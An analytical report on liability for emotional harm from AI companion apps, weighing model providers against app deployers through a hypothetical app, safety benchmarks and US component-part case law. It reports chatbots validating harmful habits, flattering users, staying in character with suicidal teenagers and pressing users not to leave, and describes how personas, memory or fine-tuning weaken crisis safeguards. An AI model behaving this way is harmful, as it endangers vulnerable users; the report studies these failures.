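# Who is responsible when a companion app harms its users emotionally: the model provider or the app deployer?

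## Who builds a companion app, and what could make each company liable?

A companion app, such as Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, offers a chatbot designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user, usually as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. The chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text. In many apps, that model comes from a different company than the one that offers the app. Some users suffer emotional harm, which here means psychological injury, from distress and dependence to diagnosed illness, and any self-harm or suicide that follows. Families have begun to sue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which has since settled, the mother of a 14-year-old sued after his suicide. The legal question is whether responsibility lies with the company that trained the model, the company that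 turned it into a companion, or both.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, of whom 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Such figures depend on what counts as a companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so general assistants such as ChatGPT qualify. Apps sold as companions are a narrower group, and their liability is probably simpler to assess, because a company whose store page offers a "Loving Boyfriend", as HiWaifu's does, can't easily claim that it didn't expect users to become attached.

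### From the model to the user

The model provider is the company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it, either as an online service or as files to download. The app deployer builds a product on that model and offers it to users. (European legislation often uses "provider" for the company behind the finished AI system, so in a European text the word may well mean the app deployer.) Other firms can sit in between. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a developer adds guardrails and specialist knowledge before the user's preferences shape it further.

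A company can also change roles. Character.AI began with its own models. According to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*, which is investor research and not a strong source, Character.AI moved to open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others after Google hired its founders in August 2024. If that is right, two lawsuits about the same app could have different model providers as defendants, depending on when the conversations took place.

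Many deployers are tiny. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had launched chatbot platforms. One built Seewa AI alone in three weeks and had nearly 400 users and roughly $100 in monthly revenue. Another, Minh Luong, ran OpenCharacter alone until he sold it, and he says it now has 100,000 users. An injured family could recover very little from a business of Seewa's size, which is one practical reason to ask whether the model provider is also liable.

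### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is anything that limits harmful behaviour, and the most fundamental ones are built into the model itself. Providers train their models on human ratings of good and bad answers, and on deliberate attacks that the model must learn to resist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human approval a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, partly because models trained on it sometimes pander to the user. This flaw is awkward to fix in a companion app because customers are paying in large part for an agreeable character.

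A provider that hosts its model can filter what users type and what the model returns, watch accounts for misuse, and cut off customers. In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toymaker whose talking teddy bear ran on an OpenAI model, after a report by the consumer group PIRG (Michigan Public, 2025). The suspension seems to have been short, because the news site Futurism soon found newer OpenAI models offered as options for the same bear. Providers appear to do even less to screen developers at sign-up. Futurism reported that when PIRG later tried to sign up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors.

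The app deployer then writes the system instructions, standing text that tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Providers decide how much authority that text has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rulebook for its models, which separates hard rules that no developer or user can override from defaults that they can. An earlier edition of the rulebook (OpenAI, 2025) uses instructions for self-harm as an example of a request where obeying a developer could cause harm. So under the rulebook, a deployer can give a character almost any personality but can't order it to help users hurt themselves. But the rulebook describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

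The last layer belongs to the app deployer alone and consists of its own filters, age checks, session limits, crisis messages and human reviewers. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about its downstream use or the safeguards outside it. Age checks are the clearest example. In its own products, OpenAI applies teenage protections to users who give an age under 18 at sign-up, and also through parental controls. In somebody else's app, the deployer runs the sign-up page, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that many small platforms only ask users to tick a box. Some apps use human review (one Romanian developer and his wife read the flagged chats on their app themselves), but Bengio and colleagues consider it often impractical for chat services with millions of users.

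App deployers also add features that work against safety and that model providers did not ask for. Rauh and colleagues examined five popular apps and found rewards for daily log-ins, relationship "levels" that unlock more intimacy, and characters that asked users to justify leaving. Seewa's developer set up automatic emails to inactive users, with lines such as "I miss you".

### Four versions of Ember

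Ember is a hypothetical companion app whose users talk to an affectionate character that remembers them. The provider released the underlying model with a crisis safeguard. If a user wrote about suicide or self-harm, the model would step out of the role-play, speak plainly and point to a crisis line. In all four versions of Ember, that safeguard no longer works. A 15-year-old who ticked a box to get in tells the character about suicidal thoughts, gets more role-play in reply, and suffers a severe psychological injury. The versions differ in why the safeguard fails and in what each company controlled.

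| Version | How the app came about | Who runs the model | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The deployer wrote system instructions that give a hosted model a persona and tell it never to break character | Provider | Filter and monitor messages, update the model, close the account |
| B | The deployer fine-tuned a hosted model through the provider's own service, using sample conversations | Provider | The same as in A, and screen the sample conversations |
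| C | The deployer downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it | Deployer | Almost nothing after release |
| D | The provider's engineers helped the deployer to design and test the integration of a hosted model | Provider | The same as in A, and object to the design before launch |

In Version B, both companies help make the model. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on new examples, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as co-creation, in which the provider contributes the base model and computing infrastructure and the downstream firm contributes its data and expertise. Ember's model was therefore fine-tuned on the provider's machines, even if nobody at the provider read the sample conversations.

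In version C the provider may not know that Ember exists, because anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a model's safeguards are much easier to remove than those of a hosted model, that nobody can recall the files after release, and that the provider cannot make users install a fix. They add that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes. *State of AI* (2026) reports that role-play makes up more than half of all use of open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Role-play includes games and fiction as well as companionship, but a company that releases a capable open model today has fair notice that some people will build characters with it, even if it doesn't know about a particular app. OpenCharacter let its users plug in open models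 whose guardrails someone had already removed.

The provider in version D can't argue that it was too far removed from the app, because its engineers saw the persona, probably heard who the customers would be, and could have tested a crisis conversation before launch.

### What the family would have to prove

Claims over an injury like this one fall mainly under tort law, which makes one party compensate another for a civil wrong. Knox and colleagues list three plausible claims against an American companion company: that it designed the product without reasonable care, that the product was defective, and that it failed to warn of the product's risks. They caution that it is still unclear which branch of tort law governs AI systems. The details of tort law vary by state, but its basic ideas are old and fairly stable.

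A company is liable for *negligence* if it owed the injured person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Ember's deployer was arguably negligent if a careful company would have tested how the app responds to a suicidal user before launching it. To win a negligence claim against the provider, the family must first show that the provider owed a duty of care to another company's customer.

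*Strict product liability* makes a commercial seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the seller was careful. The family would have to prove that Ember was defective, but not that the deployer was careless. It would also have to persuade the court that an app, or a model, is a "product".

A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, while some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For Ember in version A, the alternative is easy to describe because the model stepped out of character for users in crisis before the deployer told it not to.

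*Failure to warn* is liability for not disclosing a danger that the seller knew about or should have known about. Ember's deployer might have owed teenagers and parents a warning about dependence. The provider might have owed the deployer a warning that a persona or fine-tuning can weaken the model's response to a crisis.

*Causation* links the fault or defect to the injury. The family must show that the injury would not have happened without it, and that the injury was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (lawyers call this second part proximate cause). For the 15-year-old, the first part depends on what a working crisis response would have changed.

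Many comparable suits have failed on causation. Knox and colleagues review claims against makers of video games, fast food and social media, and find that defendants often won by blaming the plaintiff's existing tendencies or by arguing that suicide was not sufficiently foreseeable. Language models add a further difficulty because, as *Acting with AI* (2026) observes, a developer cannot predict which particular false statement a model will produce in response to a new input. The paper concludes that proximate cause risks becoming a fiction that courts apply after the event. That seems too strong for Ember, because foreseeability in negligence has usually concerned the general kind of harm, and anyone could have predicted that some lonely teenager would mention suicide to a companion, even if nobody could have predicted the character's exact words to this child. *Acting with AI* accepts that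 this broader foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but argues, more persuasively, that it does not determine how to divide fault among several parties who could all foresee the same harm.

A model provider could also argue that the deployer's elaborate prompting or fine-tuning broke the causal link between the model and the harm. The computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson described this argument in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), using the example of a terrorist group that repurposes a model for recruitment. The argument is weaker for Ember's provider, because the deployer is an ordinary paying customer, but every provider in this position would try it.

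### Why each company can blame the other

The provider has the model's test results, the record of its past failures and the ability to retrain it. The deployer knows the users, or could learn about them. Luong told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he had read many of his users' chats and that they skewed "on the younger side", yet his platform collected no data on age. Neither company sees the whole product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI products in general. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, who use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of the supply chain, which is little beyond its own contractual partners.

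In version A, the provider can argue that it delivered a model with a working safeguard, that the deployer switched the safeguard off, and that only the deployer could have found out that the user was 15. The deployer can reply, without contradicting any of this, that it could not inspect the model, that the provider knew far more about how a persona affects the model's behaviour in a crisis, and that the provider accepted payment without asking what the product was.

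It may also be hard to establish which layer failed. In their five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation, such as a character claiming feelings or a body. They traced 67 to the app's interface and 84 to text or images from the model, and could not separate the two in the remaining 20. Even the 84 are ambiguous evidence against a model provider, because a model's output also depends on the deployer's instructions. Neumann and Singh give an example of a failure that doesn't require any single part to be broken. An employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Ember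 fails by doing too little rather than too much, but an investigator would have the same difficulty identifying which layer was responsible.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes basing responsibility on who deliberately changed the system, so a customer who strips the guardrails from a hosted model takes on more liability and the developer's share shrinks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes basing it on who controls each layer, and holds that naming the downstream company as owner of the system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. The two proposals give much the same result for version C, where the deployer both made the change and runs everything. They differ for versions A and B, where the deployer made the change but the provider still operates the model and could have filtered the conversation. Shifting blame to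 the deployer in those versions also assumes that the deployer's instructions or sample conversations really did disable a safeguard that was sound when it left the provider.

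## How far can an app change the behaviour of the model it is built on?

A tester can check whether an app's instructions disabled a safeguard by sending one model the same messages under different instructions and comparing the replies. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, did this with six models and 80 invented messages about overwork, eating, loneliness and substance use. Each message described an unhealthy habit and asked the chatbot to go along with it. The models answered once with no system instructions, once as a friendly and supportive companion, and once as a companion told to give strong validation and use very warm language. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on several scales, and the researchers graded a tenth of them by hand as a check.

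The friendly companion was about as safe as the model with no instructions, but the strongly validating one was less safe. Its average score for recognising a risk was 1.26, against 1.60 without instructions, and its score for suggesting human or professional help was 0.75, against 1.26. When a user asked for encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies treated the isolation as a strength. The instructions did not mention safeguards, so a deployer could have written them in good faith and made the model less safe without knowing it.

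Four of the six models (versions of Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) accounted for the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe as before. Since the instructions were identical, the difference must come from the models or from filters around them, which are mostly the provider's work. A family suing the provider of one of the weaker models could point to the other two as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

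In late 2025, Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, a test of how instructions affect a model's treatment of its users. According to the news site ForkLog, the testers gave 15 models 800 scenarios under normal conditions, then with instructions to put human wellbeing first, and then with instructions to disregard it. Ten models turned from helpful to harmful behaviour when told to disregard wellbeing. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not, and ForkLog doesn't account for the fifteenth model. Few companion companies would write such a harsh instruction, so HumaneBench is better evidence of how much a deployer could change a model's behaviour than of what deployers actually do.

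Instructions in real apps tend to be subtler. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the system instructions in AI applications, found some that told the model to present itself as fully human, and one that told it to keep the conversation going for as long as the user wanted to talk. The auditors classed these as borderline because they also make a chatbot more pleasant to use. Personality alone can also have a large effect. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a sarcastic persona raised the harm scores of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models over the first 33 conversation turns, while a cold persona made all three less empathetic and less humanlike.

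### Was the model safe before the app changed it?

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations, and the models avoided expert-identified harms in only 53.1% of evaluations. These results make it hard to assume that a model was safe before the deployer changed it.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, provide the most useful test of current models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Half of the conversations had no added instructions. In the other half, the instructions gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and direct a teenager in immediate danger to crisis support. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without these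 instructions and 24.9% with them. (The count is strict: a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario.)

A deployer can make a model considerably safer by adding a page of instructions. It can base them on principles OpenAI has published, as the researchers did. With their instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, though many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate. The instructions also depended on knowing that the user was a teenager, which a tick-box age check doesn't establish.

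Instructions had almost no effect on the failure that Ember's 15-year-old encountered. Chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases with or without them, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Mock and colleagues tested only one set of instructions, and a better one might do more. Still, if a model often misses indirect signs even when its instructions put a teenager's safety first, the provider will struggle to blame that failure entirely on the deployer's persona.

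Without added instructions, failure rates also varied widely between models, from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mock and colleagues tested only protective instructions, so they did not test whether the newest models would resist the strongly validating persona that four older models failed to resist.

All of these tests use a second language model to grade the conversations. In *SAFE-Teen*, the grader matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of comparisons, but most of those concerned whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement was only moderate on how good a reply was, which is harder to judge. The large differences between models are probably real, but a gap of two or three points might be due to grading error.

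### Testing the finished app

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested companion apps in the form the public uses. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with simulated users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. They counted the apps' harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care, and reported the share of conversations that contained at least five.

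| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and a bully did about as badly as a best friend. That suggests the cause was either the model or something the app applies to all its characters. Liao and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effects of instructions, training and product design. Grok, a general assistant, scored about as badly as the companions, so this kind of failure doesn't require a companion design.

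The exact figures warrant caution. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but GPT-5.4 did the grading, and the researchers acknowledge that a single grader may favour some companies' models.

An earlier test of Replika produced a much lower number. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated users with conditions such as depression and eating disorders exchange 1,674 pairs of messages with the app, and classed 15.2% of its replies as harmful. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one counts single replies and the other counts whole conversations about suicide. Neither team tested an app's underlying model on its own. A court would want to compare the model with the app, and the companies are better placed than outside researchers to run that test.

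### Memory and fine-tuning

Remembering a user may also make a companion less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that stored memories made models more willing to go along with harmful requests, and that adding a structured profile raised the success rate of such requests by about another 7%. The increase was largest for self-harm and medical advice. The researchers' explanation is that a model with a user's personal history can treat a dangerous request as an understandable personal need. In most companion apps the deployer decides what to store and when to show it to the model, so the deployer can weaken a safeguard this way without using a persona or retraining the model.

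Fine-tuning goes deeper, because it alters the model itself. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that a company can compromise a model's safety features this way, on purpose or by accident. They cite experiments from 2023 in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakened safety training, and others in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The accidental case is more relevant to companion apps, because a deployer that fine-tunes a model on thousands of affectionate sample conversations may not realise that it is also changing how the model reacts to a crisis.

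Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. The 2026 tests by Mock, Liao and their colleagues compared instructions and products but did not retrain any models, so they do not show how well a current model's crisis response holds up after fine-tuning. For a hosted model, the provider could find out by repeating its safety tests on the retrained version. With an open-weight model, only the company that retrained it can test the result before users interact with it.

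### When the provider changes the model

An app's behaviour can also change without any action by the deployer, when the provider updates the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added corrective instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

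OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, its standard tests looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. It has since called that the wrong decision and promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. A deployer would have had no access to the testers' doubts.

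It is unclear whether the update reached products built by other companies, and OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April that one option for outside developers, "chatgpt-4o-latest", still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, and that OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 as a steadier alternative. An app that used the first option could therefore have received the update automatically. Apps that used the ordinary GPT-4o probably did not, because ChatGPT ran a custom version of it, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder identifies a companion app that changed that week.

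The episode is still good evidence of how such a change could happen. In any later case, it would help to know which version of the model the deployer chose and whether the provider warned the deployer that the version would change. Staying on a fixed version protects the deployer from unexpected changes but delays safety improvements. The deployer can't stay on it indefinitely, because providers eventually retire old models.

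### What each company can see

When an app uses a hosted model, the user's messages and the deployer's system instructions both pass through the provider's computers. So in version A of Ember, every time the teenager writes, the provider receives the instruction never to break character, though its staff may not notice it.

Automated classifiers, the programs that screen this traffic, mostly check the model's output rather than the user's condition. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined the published categories of 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories that were clear enough to code, 104 concerned the model's output, 25 the user's intentions, and only 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. Among the classifiers that companies run on live traffic, only OpenAI's self-harm category covered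 the user's own safety. Meta's Llama Guard has a suicide category too, but it covers replies that encourage or enable self-harm. A character that answers a suicidal message with more role-play may never write a sentence that fits that definition. The provider could therefore have the whole conversation and a classifier that works as designed, and still receive no alert. Providers may have better internal tools, which a plaintiff would want to ask about.

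Contracts can further limit what the provider sees. Some providers offer business customers agreements under which the provider keeps no data after the model replies. Depending on the terms, the provider may still screen messages as they arrive, but it can't look back through three months of a user's conversations for a pattern.

The deployer has the user's account, log-in times and usually the full chat history. It can ask for the user's age or infer it from talk of homework and teachers. It knows much less about the model. Downloading the model's files only partly helps, because they don't include a full record of how the provider trained and tested it. An outside auditor has a similar problem. Neumann and Singh point out that someone can inspect an open model and still be unable to see how the software around it works.

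| | Provider of a hosted model | Provider of a downloaded model | App deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Receives them with the messages | No view | Writes them |
| Conversations | Can screen them, and review them later if it keeps them | No view | Can keep and review them |
| User's age | Only what the chats reveal or the deployer passes on | No view | Can ask, check or infer |
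| Months of use | Only if it keeps records that distinguish users | No view | Can follow each account |
| The model's training and original safety tests | Full view | Full view | What the provider discloses |

### Months of use

The conversations in the tests by Mock and Liao end after 20 exchanges, a number that a companion app's user may reach early in the day. Juneja and Lomidze came a little closer to ordinary use by first giving each Replika account a history of 40 friendly exchanges. Longer experiments have had differing results. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, but moved back towards their normal behaviour as the conversation went on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, instead drifted away from its usual assistant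 character while talking to an emotionally vulnerable user. It promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

The second experiment is closer to what happens in a companion app, but it is a single example and doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also found that limiting the drift inside the model led it to suggest contact with other people. A deployer that rents a hosted model generally can't apply this fix because it has no access to the model's internals.

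Neither experiment reproduces a relationship that lasts for months. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years, and argue that the harms build up over weeks and months rather than in single exchanges. The participants were all adults who volunteered through Reddit communities about AI companions, so the interviews can't show how common such harm is or how it develops in teenagers.

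The tests are much stronger evidence about who can control a model's behaviour than about whether that behaviour injured a user. They show that a deployer's instructions can make a model safer or more dangerous, that some models resist bad instructions far better than others, and that a provider could discover this about its own model before selling access to it. But they grade replies to simulated users, so they don't measure whether real users become dependent or ill. They cannot show that a particular user would have been less attached after six months with a different model, or would have recovered if the character had once stepped out of its role. Evidence of that would have to come largely from the user's own history with the app, which the deployer usually holds.

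## When is the supplier of a part liable for the finished product?

American courts mainly use the component-part doctrine to decide who pays when one company's part ends up in another company's dangerous product. The doctrine limits when the part's supplier is liable. Its standard wording is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement has no force in a state until the courts there adopt it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), noting that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine.

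Under Section 5, an injured person can hold the supplier liable in two ways. One is to prove that the part itself was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the part was sound, the injured person must prove that the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm. A supplier that sells a sound part and does not participate in the design is not liable, even if the finished product is defective.

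The facts of *Davis* are a good deal like Ember in version A. Sharp bought presses from Komatsu for a production line in its microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. The line's layout, which another supplier drew to Sharp's specifications, put an unloading robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. In 1996 a worker reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. (The Tennessee Supreme Court did not decide who should win. A federal appeals court had asked it only what the state's law was.)

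The Restatement explains in its comments that it would be unfair to hold a supplier liable for someone else's poor use of a sound part. It would also be inefficient, because the supplier would have to scrutinise products it did not help develop and second-guess a company already responsible for them. For a cheap part with many uses, that work could cost more than the part. One federal appeals court refused on these grounds to hold the supplier of a machine's chain liable when a worker caught her hand in the machine, which was used to clean pig intestines.

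### DuPont and the jaw implants

The litigation over Teflon jaw implants shows how far this protection can reach. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a former DuPont scientist, invented a spongy implant material made partly from DuPont's Teflon. His company, Vitek, used it in jaw joint implants, which the US Food and Drug Administration allowed on the market in 1983. The implants' Teflon film wore into particles that damaged the surrounding bone, and many patients needed further surgery. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont.

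DuPont had known that Homsy wanted Teflon for medical use. In 1967 it wrote to the hospital where he worked, saying that it neither made nor tested Teflon for that purpose. It also wrote that published studies had found that pure Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. DuPont supplied the material only after the hospital agreed in writing to rely on its own medical judgement.

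In *Apperson v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company* (1994), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law, ruled for DuPont. The judges drew on two examples from an older Restatement. Someone who sells coffee beans contaminated with arsenic probably remains liable after another company roasts them, but a maker of pig iron is less likely to be liable when a remote buyer turns it into an unsuitable tricycle. Teflon was like the pig iron because it had many safe uses and became dangerous only in Vitek's device. The court also found that DuPont had told Vitek everything it knew, and that knowing which product a part will go into is very different from anticipating that product's hazards.

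Two years later, in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the Eighth Circuit reached the same result for about 280 consolidated cases. It held that DuPont's ability to foresee the danger was irrelevant, and that the film itself had no design defect, since a differently designed film would not have been the same material. One judge dissented, arguing that a supplier should not escape liability if it knows how a customer will use its material and that the material is dangerous in that use whatever the design.

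DuPont lost at least one trial, in Oregon, where a patient won $468,000, according to the Gray Sheet's trade report *DuPont*. Courts had dismissed 71 other cases by then. But by 1998 the House Judiciary Committee had found no final judgment that held a supplier of implant materials liable, according to its report *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*.

Winning was still expensive. According to a letter from DuPont's lawyer, which the committee cites, the company had faced 651 suits in 41 states over ten years and spent several million dollars defending itself, all over less than $100 worth of Teflon. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in 1989 and later stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also left the medical market, and the committee feared that patients would lose access to life-saving devices.

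Under the U.S. *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it delivered did not meet the contract or specifications. A court can dismiss the supplier from a lawsuit before the patient's lawyers have fully examined its files. After a judgment against the implant maker, the court can bring the supplier back if the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm and the patient is unlikely to recover the full award from anyone else.

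Five committee members opposed the bill, objecting that it would protect even suppliers who knew their product would injure people. They also doubted that there was a shortage, citing a review which found that almost every implant supposedly at risk still had several manufacturers. But a company can keep making implants for a while from stockpiled materials, so the review is weaker evidence than it seems. The members proposed instead that implant makers indemnify their suppliers or add them to their insurance, which would not help much if the implant maker were as small as some companion-app businesses.

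Both sides of the companion-app debate can use this history. Suppliers left the market even though the law already favoured them, so a favourable rule may not reassure model providers unless courts can apply it quickly and cheaply. But Congress wrote the exception for implants that keep people alive or improve their lives, and nobody has shown that companion apps deserve the same treatment.

### Where the protection stops

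In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court also ruled for the suppliers, but its reasoning is less favorable to a company that hosts a model. Crane and another company had sold valves and pumps for Navy warships during the Second World War. Patrick O'Neil served on one of the ships in the 1960s and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos, which came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for another manufacturer's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. The companies were not liable merely because they could foresee the use of asbestos with their equipment.

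The judges reasoned that manufacturers in this position generally have no continuing business relationship with each other, can't put pressure on each other to make safer products, and earn nothing from the product that did the harm. Almost none of this is true of the provider of a hosted model. Ember's provider processes every message, earns money from the deployer's use of the model, and can close the account. These differences don't make the provider liable under section 5. But the court said that the policies behind strict liability largely determine whether it should apply in a new setting, and here they favour the family. If the deployer downloaded an open-weight model, the provider is much more like Crane.

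In the California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a foundry worker developed lung disease after decades around molten metal and the dust from plaster, sand and limestone. The suppliers argued that they had merely provided raw materials. The court held that the component-part doctrine did not apply, because it covers sound parts that a manufacturer transforms into a different product, which then injures its user through a defect of its own. The worker's complaint was that the supplied materials themselves had injured him while the foundry used them exactly as the suppliers intended. (The court distinguished its recent decision in *Webb v. Special Electric*, which concerned a supplier's warnings about raw asbestos.)

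A family suing Ember's provider could similarly argue that in version A the deployer only wrote text for the model to follow, without transforming the model, and that the model's replies injured the teenager. The provider would answer that Ember, with its persona, memory and sign-up page, is a different product from the model, and that the provider never intended anyone to use the model this way. That answer would be hard to believe from a provider that advertises its model for companions. But winning this point would only remove a defence. The family would still have to prove a design defect or an inadequate warning, as the foundry worker had to.

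The US Supreme Court made a further exception in 2019 for injuries at sea, in a case about equipment that needed asbestos parts or insulation to work as intended. According to SCOTUSblog's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the 6–3 ruling means a manufacturer must warn if its product requires another part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. Under section 5, by contrast, a supplier generally has to warn only about its own part, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. A lonely teenager probably won't realise that a persona can weaken a chatbot's crisis response, but a language model doesn't require a persona the way a steam pump may require insulation. So *DeVries* would probably not help Ember's family much, even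 if a state court chose to follow it for injuries on land.

### Is a language model more like Teflon or a press?

A language model, like Teflon, has many uses. The same model can write software, translate a contract and play a fictional character, and its provider can't study every customer's business. But a manufacturer has to shape Teflon before it is useful, whereas a model can already hold a conversation when the customer gets it. The provider has also trained how it speaks and how it responds to a crisis. This makes it more like Komatsu's press, a complete machine with its own safety device, which the buyer uses as part of a larger system.

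Courts have applied the doctrine to furnaces and valves as well as plastics, so the comparison with a machine does not settle the matter. The California judges in *O'Neil* left open whether the doctrine covers only interchangeable parts, and members of Congress who opposed the 1998 bill complained that it protected intricate components along with raw materials. The law professor Fischer (2002) wrote that the cases "often appear confused and contradictory". It probably matters more whether the danger was already in the part or arose from what the buyer did with it.

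On this point, the Teflon decisions may help families more than providers. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that nobody could make the film safer and still have the same film, and DuPont's opponents could not show otherwise. But a model that keeps its safeguards under a persona is still a general-purpose model. The two models that held up in Lalwani and Salam's test suggest that such a design is possible, although the test did not cover suicide.

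The provider's best reply is that its customers pay for a model that follows a persona. A novelist may want a character who never steps out of the story, and a model that recommended a crisis line whenever a character despaired would be a poor tool for fiction. If the instruction never to break character is useful in most products but dangerous in Ember, the fault lies in Ember's design, as it did in Vitek's.

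This argument is convincing for personas in general, but less so for the crisis response. The provider could train the model to treat a user's own suicidal thoughts differently from a fictional character's, and it evidently thought the safeguard worth building. A jury could reasonably find the model defective if one ordinary line of system instructions can disable the safeguard, but the claim is much weaker if disabling it takes deliberate retraining.

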